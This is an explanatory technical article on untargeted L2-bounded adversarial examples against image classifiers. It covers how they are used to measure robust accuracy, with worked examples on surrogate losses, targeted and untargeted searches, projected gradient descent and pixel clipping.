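# Untargeted L2-bounded adversarial examples and how they are used to measure classifier robustness

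## What an untargeted L2-bounded adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the most studied case, the model is an image classifier and the alteration is a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. An L2-bounded attack may only make changes whose Euclidean length stays within a set limit, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. Researchers run these attacks mainly to measure how robust a classifier is, and a standard measure is the share of test images on which a good attack fails.

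The current form of the problem dates from 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) searched for the input that most lowers a detector's score while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They found that adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied a similar search to image networks, measured the change by its L2 norm, and introduced the term "adversarial examples".

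### The objective

A classifier takes an input x and gives each class c a score f_c(x), called its logit. For an image, x is a list of d pixel values. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Most neural networks then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. Softmax doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the logits alone determine the predicted label.

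A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so d is three times the number of pixels. Each value lies between 0 and 1, but image files store it as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why many numbers in this literature have 255 in the denominator.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers, to the image. Its L2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

On the 0-to-1 scale, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, turning one grey pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of length 1. Given the correct label y and a radius ε, an untargeted L2-bounded attack looks for a δ that meets three conditions:

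- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, so the altered image lies in a ball of radius ε around the original;
- x + δ lies in [0, 1]^d, so the result is still a valid image;
- argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y, so the predicted label is wrong.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with the L2 ball as one of several permitted sets of perturbations.

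A targeted attack swaps the last condition for a stricter one, that the predicted label be some chosen class t. Every successful targeted perturbation is therefore also a successful untargeted one, and the shortest untargeted perturbation is as long as the shortest targeted perturbation for whichever wrong class is nearest. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful for this reason and leave them aside. For someone measuring a classifier the same fact cuts the other way. Withstanding untargeted attacks is the harder test, since every wrong class is a way to fail it. (Readers of the security literature will also meet the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", which *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses for untargeted and targeted attacks.)

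The attacker normally has white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters and so to its gradients, which give the rate at which each logit changes with each pixel. Biggio and colleagues called this perfect knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify assuming it with a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret. A white-box attacker can also do anything that a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs, can do. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack within the radius therefore withstands every black-box attack within it too, but the converse does not hold.

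There are two ways to pose the search. A fixed-radius attack takes ε as given and looks for a misclassified point anywhere in the ball, typically by driving the classifier's error as high as it will go. A minimum-norm attack has no radius and looks for the shortest perturbation that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d and argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into these two families, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) states the minimum-norm problem in this untargeted form.

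An exact answer to either problem would also answer the other. If r(x) is the length of the shortest successful perturbation, the ball of radius ε contains an adversarial example exactly when r(x) ≤ ε, so knowing r(x) answers the fixed-radius question at every radius. Conversely, a method that always answered the fixed-radius question correctly could be used to find r(x) by bisection. Suppose the ball of radius 1 contains a misclassified point. The next radius to test is 0.5, followed by 0.25 if that ball also contains a misclassified point, or 0.75 if it doesn't. Bisection works because the balls are nested, so a misclassified point in a small ball also lies in every larger one. Each test halves the interval that contains r(x), and ten tests narrow it to a width of about 0.001.

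Carlini and colleagues list two common measures of robustness: the average worst-case loss within a given perturbation budget, and the average or median minimum distance to an adversarial example. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average worst-case loss is the share of inputs that can be misclassified within the budget, and robust accuracy is the remaining share.

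### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only overstate it

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs for which the classifier assigns the input's correct label to every valid point within L2 distance ε. Equivalently, it is the share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distance r(x) is greater than ε.

The ball includes its own centre, so an input that the classifier gets wrong without any change has r(x) = 0 and counts as a failure at every radius. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a classifier with 80% accuracy, for which the easiest attack needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases. At ε = 0, robust accuracy is the accuracy on unaltered images, also known as clean accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as ε grows.

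Papers count adversarial examples differently, and the differences are large enough to matter. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers use the term only when the original input was classified correctly, while others require only that the label change. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 540 of those 900. The remaining 360 images give a measured robust accuracy of 36%. Cinà and colleagues define the attack's success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which here is 64%. Counting successes only among the 900 correctly classified images gives a success rate of 60%, and subtracting that from 100% gives 40% instead of the robust accuracy of 36%.

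The 36% is an upper bound on the true value because an attack can miss a misclassified point that exists. A successful attack produces a particular δ, which anybody can check by measuring its length, confirming that x + δ is a valid image and running the classifier on it. The result holds however clever the defence is. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with these settings and this much computing time, did not find a misclassified point. The 540 broken images are therefore certainly not robust, while the 360 survivors are a mixture of robust images and non-robust images that the attack failed to break.

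A second attack can lower the estimate but not raise it. If it breaks 30 of the 360 inputs that survived the first attack, the estimate drops to 33%, and if it breaks none, the estimate stays at 36%. Minimum-norm attacks also err in only one direction. Scionis and colleagues express this as an inequality in which the distance an attack returns is always at least the true minimum distance. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each input can therefore bring the estimate closer to the true minimum, but never below it.

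Computing robust accuracy exactly would be better, but Croce and colleagues note that for balls of this kind the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method keeps the running time manageable as the network grows. Proofs that no adversarial example exists in the ball give a lower bound on robust accuracy instead. They are harder to obtain than attacks, and the bound is often well below the true value.

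### A linear classifier worked by hand

The problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a single score, s(x) = w·x + b, and predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. This is the same as giving class A the logit s(x) and class B a constant logit of 0. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −3.8, and let x = (0.8, 0.6) be a point whose correct label is A. Its score is 2.4 + 2.4 − 3.8 = 1.0, so the classifier labels it correctly.

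Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. An attack must bring the score down by 1.0, and the question is how short a δ will do it. The change in score can never exceed ‖w‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit only when δ points exactly along w or exactly against it. Here ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of length buys at most 5 units of score, and the point lies 1.0/5 = 0.2 from the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation runs straight against w:

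δ = −(s(x)/‖w‖₂²) w = −(1.0/25)(3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16).

The perturbation has length √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2. It moves the input to (0.68, 0.44), where the score is 2.04 + 1.76 − 3.8 = 0. This point is on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction makes the score negative. An adversarial example therefore exists at radius 0.25. None exists at radius 0.15, and in this case that is proven rather than inferred from a failed search.

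Keeping pixels within their valid range can increase the minimum distance to an adversarial example. At the point (1, 0.05), the same classifier has a score of 3 + 0.2 − 3.8 = −0.6 and predicts B. The boundary is 0.12 away, but the shortest route to it, (0.072, 0.096), would push the first coordinate above 1. The shortest route within the range is to raise only the second coordinate, by 0.15, a distance a quarter greater than the formula gives.

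With more than two classes, every wrong class has its own boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write out the general case. Class k, with weights w_k, lies at a distance of

(f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_k − w_y‖₂

from a point with label y, and r(x) is the smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes. The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest logit. A class whose logit trails by 1.0 and whose weights differ from those of y by a vector of length 2 is 0.5 away. Another class may trail by 1.5 and still be closer, at 0.3, if its weights differ by a vector of length 5. An untargeted attack that fixes on the runner-up would miss it.

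Neural networks are not linear and have no such formula. Near a given image, though, the gradient of the difference between two logits plays the same role as w in the linear case, and most white-box attacks use this fact.

### Worst-case and random directions

In the worked example, the attacker moves straight toward the boundary. Lowering only the second coordinate would take a step of 0.25, and lowering only the first would take 0.33. A step along (4, −3) runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. In two dimensions, a poor choice of direction usually doesn't make the required step much longer, but with thousands of dimensions nearly every direction is a poor choice.

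The squared components of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1. No direction is special, so the squared component along w is 1/d on average, and the component itself is typically about 1/√d in size. A random step of length t therefore moves the point toward or away from the boundary by only about t/√d. To cover a distance r(x), the step has to be about √d times as long as r(x). For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, so a point 0.2 from the boundary would need a random step of about 11.

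Fawzi and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers and extended it to nonlinear ones whose decision boundary curves little enough. They also studied the case between random noise and a full attack, in which the attacker chooses the best perturbation inside a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then √(d/m) times the minimum. With one hundredth of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length, which may still be hard to see. They tested the prediction on four networks that classify digits, small photographs or large photographs, using 1,000 images for each network. Even with one hundredth of the dimensions, the average measured length was within about 10% of √(d/m) times the minimum distance that their search found.

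Their theorem is weakest for a single random direction, because the curvature it allows shrinks in proportion to m/d. For that case the better evidence is a direct measurement. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, drew random noise around 200 photographs and recorded how large the noise had to be before VGG-19, a standard image network, misclassified 1.5% of the samples. A simple formula, with its one constant carried over from a linear digit classifier, predicted the results closely. For L2 noise it comes to roughly half of √d times the worst-case distance, or about 200 times that distance for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. (The factor is half of √d and not the whole of it because 1.5% is a lenient threshold, which the luckiest samples meet early.)

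Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the gap between adversarial perturbations and random noise in their first experiments, on 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. They reported distortion as a root-mean-square change per pixel; multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives the L2 norm. For one small network, adversarial perturbations with an average L2 norm of about 1.8 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, but Gaussian noise with a norm of about 8.4 caused errors on only 4.3% of them.

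So a classifier can be accurate on very noisy images and still have an adversarial example very close to nearly every image. Random sampling is unlikely to find these examples, so measuring r(x) requires a directed search. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

### How large the usual radii are

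Most of this literature uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and many networks take them as inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528. The usual L2 radius is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and much of the work on ImageNet uses 3.

If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, each of the d coordinates changes by ε/√d. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.5, that is 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps an image file can record. On ImageNet with ε = 3, it is 3/388, or about 2/255. The attacker may also concentrate the perturbation on a few coordinates. A radius of 0.5 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by half its range if everything else stays the same, and a radius of 3 is enough to turn three pixels from black to white.

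The meaning of an L2 radius also depends on the image's resolution. RobustBench includes ImageNet models that work at different resolutions, and for a network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, an L2 radius of 3 spread evenly over the image is only about 1.5/255 per value.

The other common way to limit an attacker is to bound the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The allowed perturbations then form a cube. RobustBench sets the L-infinity radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table compares these cubes with the L2 balls, ignoring the requirement that pixel values stay in their valid range.

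| Permitted changes | Greatest L2 length | Greatest change to one value | Change per value when spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity radius 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet at 224×224, L2 radius 3 | 3 | the full range | 2/255 |
| ImageNet at 224×224, L-infinity radius 4/255 | 6.09 | 4/255 | 4/255 |

Neither the L2 ball of radius 0.5 nor the L-infinity cube of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) contains the other. If only one value changes, the L2 ball allows a change about sixteen times as large as the cube does. But a corner of the cube, where all 3,072 values have changed by 8/255, lies at an L2 distance of (8/255)·√3,072 ≈ 1.74 from the centre, about three and a half times the L2 ball's radius.

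Depending on the classifier, the L2 ball may contain an adversarial example when the cube does not, or the reverse, so no fixed conversion between the two radii works for every classifier. For linear classifiers, Franceschi and colleagues give the distance to the boundary in every Lp norm. The L2 distance is |s(x)| divided by ‖w‖₂, and the L-infinity distance is |s(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the worked example, the L-infinity distance is 1.0/7, or about 0.14, and the attacker reaches the boundary by lowering both coordinates by 1/7. Two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 show how the norms can disagree. The first uses a single colour value, and the input is 0.1 from its boundary in both norms, so the L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an adversarial example and the cube does not. The second gives all 3,072 values equal weight, and the input is at an L2 distance of 1.0 from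 its boundary. The L-infinity distance is 1.0/55.4, or about 0.018, so the cube contains an adversarial example and the L2 ball does not.

Any choice of radius assumes that the true label is the same everywhere in the ball. Szegedy and colleagues state this as an expectation that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter what an image shows, and Croce and colleagues use radii from earlier work that researchers chose with this assumption in mind. The definition depends on the assumption because it compares every prediction with y, the label of the original image. If the ball around a handwritten 4 included a genuine 9, a classifier that answered "9" there would be right, but robust accuracy would still record a failure. How far the assumption holds for real images is an empirical question. A small radius makes it plausible, which is a large part of why the usual radii are small.

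## Loss functions that stand in for "any wrong label"

Attacks on neural networks usually search by following a gradient, but the misclassification condition does not provide a useful one. If a perturbation scores 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right, the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to the image almost never changes the label. At the decision boundary the score jumps, so its gradient is undefined. These attacks therefore use a surrogate loss, a function of the logits that varies continuously with the image and generally grows as the prediction gets worse.

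### Three surrogate losses

Write z_c for the logit of class c at the perturbed image, y for the correct label and p_c for the softmax probability of class c. The cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for training classifiers, is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_c exp(z_c).

It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and it grows without limit as p_y falls. Its gradient with respect to the image is a sum over the wrong classes:

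∇CE = Σ_{c≠y} p_c ∇(z_c − z_y).

Each term points in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between one wrong class and the correct class, and is weighted by that wrong class's current probability.

The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

M = max_{c≠y} z_c − z_y.

Many papers call z_k − z_y the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, where z_y is the correct class's score and z_k is the highest score among the wrong classes. Ties aside, the loss is positive exactly when the classifier's label is wrong. Its gradient is ∇(z_k − z_y), so the other classes' scores don't contribute to it.

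Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a third option, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. It divides the margin by another gap between logits:

DLR = (max_{c≠y} z_c − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) are the logits in descending order. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is right and is positive once it is wrong. With r standing for (z_y − z_(2)) / (z_y − z_(3)), the gradient for a correctly classified image is

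∇DLR = [∇z_(2) − (1 − r)∇z_y − r∇z_(3)] / (z_y − z_(3)).

This raises the runner-up's score and lowers the scores of the correct class and the third-place class. As the runner-up's score approaches that of the correct class, r shrinks to zero and the direction becomes that of the margin loss.

### What happens when the logits are large

Suppose a four-class classifier gives an image the logits (10, 7, 4, 1), and the first class is correct. The margin loss is 7 − 10 = −3. The ratio loss is −3/(10 − 4) = −0.5. The correct class has a probability of 0.950, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.950, or about 0.05. The table also shows each loss when all four logits are ten times larger.

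| Loss | Value at (10, 7, 4, 1) | Derivative with respect to each logit there | Value at (100, 70, 40, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.051 | (−0.050, 0.047, 0.002, 0.0001) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Margin | −3 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −30 |
| Ratio | −0.5 | (−1/12, 1/6, −1/12, 0) | −0.5 |

Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no predictions, so the classifier is as robust as before. The ratio loss and its gradient stay the same. The margin loss and its gradient grow tenfold, but the gradient keeps its direction. The cross-entropy gradient becomes about fifty billion times shorter, even counting the tenfold increase from the larger logits.

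Rounding causes the attack to fail, rather than the gradient's short length, which L2 attacks usually rescale to a fixed value. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rounding in detail. Standard 32-bit arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1. The derivative with respect to the correct logit, p_y − 1, is then exactly 0, while the derivative for the runner-up is still 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. As a result, the attack raises the runner-up's logit whether or not the correct logit rises with it. If the logits are a hundred times larger than the original ones, the runner-up's probability is e⁻³⁰⁰, which is too small for the format to represent, and the whole gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner found logits inflated by about this much in networks trained with a defence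 called defensive distillation.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier that another group had published as a defence. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss step by step and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. They used cross-entropy loss and an L-infinity radius of 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had almost no effect. When they divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, the same attack gave a far lower robust accuracy. In their wider tests, the model's accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 78.94% under attack with cross-entropy, and about 40% under attack with the margin loss.

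The margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits, though more mildly. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this to defend against black-box attackers by multiplying the logits by a random positive factor, which leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the attacker's loss fluctuate. The ratio loss would cancel the factor if the same factor applies to all the logits of a given query.

### How much the choice of loss matters

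Even in exact arithmetic, raising the cross-entropy does not always bring an image closer to misclassification. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace this to the loss's original purpose. In training, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error. An attack raises the same bound, which does not guarantee that the error will rise.

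Their example compares two points in the ball, here with ten classes. At the first point, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the predicted label is right. At the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, so the predicted label is wrong. Cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attack that maximises it picks the first and misses the adversarial example. The margin loss is negative at the first point and positive at the second. Robey and colleagues prove that, in general, the ball contains an adversarial example exactly when the maximum of the margin loss over the ball is positive.

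Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice matters for a minimum-norm attack. They minimised the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times an objective, and tried seven objectives. One was cross-entropy, four others used the softmax probabilities, and two used the gap between logits. They combined each with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1:

- clipping the image after every step;
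- building the clipping into the objective;
- writing each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2, which always lies in the valid range, and searching over w.

The test covered 1,000 attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 rounds of search for the best c and 10,000 gradient steps in each round. All the attacks were targeted, but the results for the easiest wrong class correspond to an untargeted attack. For that class, the simpler of the two logit-gap objectives always succeeded. Its average L2 distance ranged from 1.94 to 2.18 across the different ways of handling pixel limits, so that choice mattered little.

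The worst objective needed about three times the distance of the best. With clipping built in, for instance, an objective that pushed the target's probability above one half needed an average distance of 6.52, against 2.18 for the logit gap. Three of the probability-based objectives also failed in up to 23% of cases. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but in their results it never failed, and its distances for the easiest class were 18% to 34% longer than those of the logit gap.

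Their explanation concerns the constant c. Along the line from an image to an adversarial example, the logits change almost linearly, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly flat. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, so distance then has almost no effect on the search.

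A fixed-radius attack has no such constant to balance. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made little difference when attacking models trained to resist L2 perturbations. They ran the same attack with cross-entropy, margin and ratio losses on five CIFAR-10 models at radius 0.5 and one ImageNet model at radius 3. The highest and lowest robust accuracies differed by 0.35 to 0.60 percentage points on each CIFAR-10 model and by 0.8 points on the ImageNet model. Cross-entropy gave the lowest robust accuracy on four of the five CIFAR-10 models.

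Six models are a small sample, though, and cross-entropy happened to work on all of them. Among the 43 models that Croce and Hein tested in the L-infinity norm, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with the ratio loss. The gap was much larger for some models, one of which kept 85.58% under cross-entropy but less than 1% under the margin loss. An evaluator can't know in advance whether cross-entropy will fail on an unfamiliar L2 defence. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) concludes that no single surrogate is reliable enough alone. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss in one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with the ratio loss lowered it by 1.39.

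### One untargeted search, or one search per wrong class

An attacker can also search for any wrong label indirectly, by maximising z_t − z_y separately for each wrong class t and counting the image as broken if any run ends in a wrong label. Robey and colleagues prove that, with a perfect search, this gives the same answer as maximising the margin loss directly. Real searches are imperfect, and Carlini and Wagner say that the direct untargeted attack takes less computation than the class-by-class one but is often less accurate.

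Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted attacks using the ratio loss. The untargeted attack had five random starts, and the targeted attack had one run at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. For the targeted runs, they replaced the highest wrong logit with z_t and changed the denominator to z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2, because with the old denominator the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was in third place. On the five CIFAR-10 models with an L2 radius of 0.5, robust accuracy was 0.44, 0.58, 0.96, 1.27 and 2.03 points lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one. On the ImageNet model with a radius of 3, it was 2.6 points lower (28.3% compared with 30.9%). For these models, attacking classes one at a time mattered more than the choice between the three losses.

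Nine runs take more computing time than five, but that is probably not the main reason the class-by-class attack does better. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, gave both kinds of attack the same computing budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in the L-infinity norm, and the class-by-class attack still did better. On CIFAR-10, a single start per class outperformed hundreds of starts of the ordinary attack.

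A one-dimensional example shows why an attack on the margin loss can miss adversarial examples that targeted attacks find. Suppose the input can move by a distance δ between −1 and 1. One wrong class trails the correct class by 0.5 − 0.4δ, and another trails it by 0.5 + 0.8δ. At δ = 1 the first wrong class is still 0.1 behind, and at δ = −1 the second is 0.3 ahead, so adversarial examples exist only on the left. The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is closer to the correct one, which makes it a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. An attack that starts on the right therefore climbs to δ = 1 and stays there. Each random start has an even chance of landing on the left, so two starts succeed 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed because each logit difference is a straight line, and gradient ascent reaches its maximum from any start.

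The same argument works in any number of dimensions if the classifier is linear throughout the permitted region and that region is convex. An L2 ball cut off at the pixel limits is convex. Gowal and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. The ordinary attack with two starts always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A robust classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack does worst on the models where careful testing matters most.

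Real networks are only roughly linear near an image. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are fairly close to linear, but the MNIST model that Gowal and colleagues tested is not. On that model, many random starts with the ordinary loss did slightly better than separate runs for each class.

A better untargeted loss can recover most of the difference. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the top two, multiply by a factor recomputed at every step, and apply ordinary cross-entropy. On five L2-trained CIFAR-10 models, one untargeted run of 100 steps came within 0.07 percentage points of AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps. Two of those models also appear in Croce and Hein's comparison, where the nine targeted runs left them at 66.44% and 66.09% accuracy. The single untargeted run left them at 66.49% and 66.16%.

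Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That may not be the whole explanation, because the margin loss has no exponentials to round and still did worse on all five models. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong class counts. With logits of (10, 7, 4, 1), ordinary cross-entropy puts 95% of its weight on the runner-up. After rescaling, the runner-up gets about two thirds and the other two classes share the rest, so the search depends less on the runner-up being the right class to target.

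With 1,000 classes, running the attack once for every target class is rarely practical. At 100 steps per run, 999 targets take 99,900 forward and 99,900 backward passes per image, compared with 100 of each for a single untargeted run. Attacks therefore usually target only the classes with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues found that on three ImageNet models, targeting even the top two was enough to beat the ordinary attack with the same amount of computation. AutoAttack targets nine, which still takes 900 forward and 900 backward passes.

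However, the classes with the highest logits are not always the best targets. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break but that could be broken by targeting the class with the 18th or 52nd highest logit. MALT instead ranks classes by estimated distance, using the formula for linear classifiers with gradients in place of weights. It scores 100 candidates, which takes 100 backward passes, and then targets the nine with the smallest estimated distances. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more, with at most 1,900 passes per image instead of 9,727.

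## Searching inside a ball of fixed radius

The fixed-radius attack that needs the least computation calculates the gradient once, at the original image, and takes one step of length ε. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many shorter steps.

### A single step

Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. A short perturbation raises the loss by about g·δ, so the best single step is the δ of length at most ε that makes g·δ as large as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ can never exceed ‖g‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, and as in the linear example it reaches that limit only when δ points along g. The best step therefore points along g and uses the whole radius:

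δ = ε g/‖g‖₂.

The better-known fast gradient sign method uses ε·sign(g) instead, which moves every pixel value up or down by ε. This is the best step under an L-infinity limit, which lets each value change by up to ε independently. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists both formulas. Under an L2 limit, the sign step must be scaled down to length ε, so it raises g·δ by only ε‖g‖₁/√d, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is about 80% of the best possible gain if the entries of g follow a bell curve, but only about 10% if one entry in a hundred accounts for almost the whole gradient.

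Written descriptions of L2 attacks sometimes still take the sign of the gradient. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) combines a sign step with L2 rescaling. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) normalise the gradient and then take its sign, which undoes the normalisation. Their formula, taken literally, would turn a step size of 0.2 into a step of length 0.2·√3,072 ≈ 11 on CIFAR-10, where the radius is 1.0. Their text describes a step along the unit gradient, so the sign may be a mistake in the formula.

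### Projected gradient descent

One run of PGD under an L2 limit goes as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current point and add α g/‖g‖₂ to the perturbation, where α is the step size.
3. Multiply the perturbation by min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂), which shortens it to ε if it is too long and otherwise leaves it alone.
4. Clip every value of x + δ to the range 0 to 1.
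5. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise go back to the second step, until the steps run out.

The fifth item is easy to overlook. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries did not check for success at intermediate steps. Cinà and colleagues add that many attack implementations return the last point rather than the best one. A search that enters a misclassified region and then leaves it therefore counts as a failure.

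A small example shows what the extra steps achieve. Take an image with two pixel values, both 0.4, and write the perturbation as (a, b). Suppose the margin loss is

M = −0.45 + 0.3a + 0.4b + b²,

so that its gradient is (0.3, 0.4 + 2b). The radius is 0.5. At the original image the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), and the single-step attack moves to (0.3, 0.4). The margin there is −0.04, so the label is still right. PGD with a step size of 0.3, started at the original image, does better:

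| Step | Gradient | Perturbation after the step | Its length | After rescaling | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.180, 0.240) | 0.300 | (0.180, 0.240) | −0.242 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.88) | (0.277, 0.524) | 0.593 | (0.234, 0.442) | −0.008 |
| 3 | (0.3, 1.284) | (0.302, 0.734) | 0.794 | (0.190, 0.462) | +0.006 |

As b grows, the gradient points more toward the second pixel, and so do PGD's steps. After three steps, the classifier's label is wrong. Further steps would move the perturbation along the circle toward (0.106, 0.489), where the margin reaches its maximum of about 0.016.

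Once the perturbation lies on the surface of the ball, rescaling cancels the outward part of each step, leaving only the sideways part. The search stops where the gradient points straight outward, because δ + α g/‖g‖₂ then has the same direction as δ for any step size α. Sign steps in the L-infinity norm have no such stopping point. Doldo and colleagues found that these steps often cycle on the boundary, in the simplest case alternating between two points on either side of the best one.

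### Clipping to valid pixels

Clipping after rescaling cannot move the image outside the ball. The original value of each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so clipping moves an out-of-range value back toward the original and never past it. Since no |δᵢ| grows, the length of δ cannot grow.

The result is not generally the nearest permitted point, though, which a true projection would return. Suppose the original image is (0.7, 0.2), the radius is 0.5, and a step produces the perturbation (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Rescaling gives (0.4, 0.3). This makes the first pixel 1.1, and clipping it to 1 leaves the perturbation (0.3, 0.3), which has length 0.42. The nearest permitted perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which has the full length of 0.5 and lies 0.54 from (0.8, 0.6), compared with 0.58 for the clipped one.

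Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that the opposite order, clipping first and then rescaling, also always gives a permitted point. In the example, this order gives (0.22, 0.45), which has the full length of 0.5 but is 0.60 from the starting point, so it isn't the projection either.

Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact way to recover the lost length. They look for the factor η that makes the perturbation exactly ε long after clipping. If rᵢ is the room that pixel i has in the direction of δᵢ, the squared length after clipping is

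Σᵢ min(η²δᵢ², rᵢ²).

The sum is piecewise linear in η², with a bend wherever a pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the bends and adding up the pieces shows where the sum reaches ε². In the example, the first pixel has reached its limit and contributes 0.09, so 0.09 + 0.36η² = 0.25, which gives η = 2/3 and a perturbation of (0.3, 0.4).

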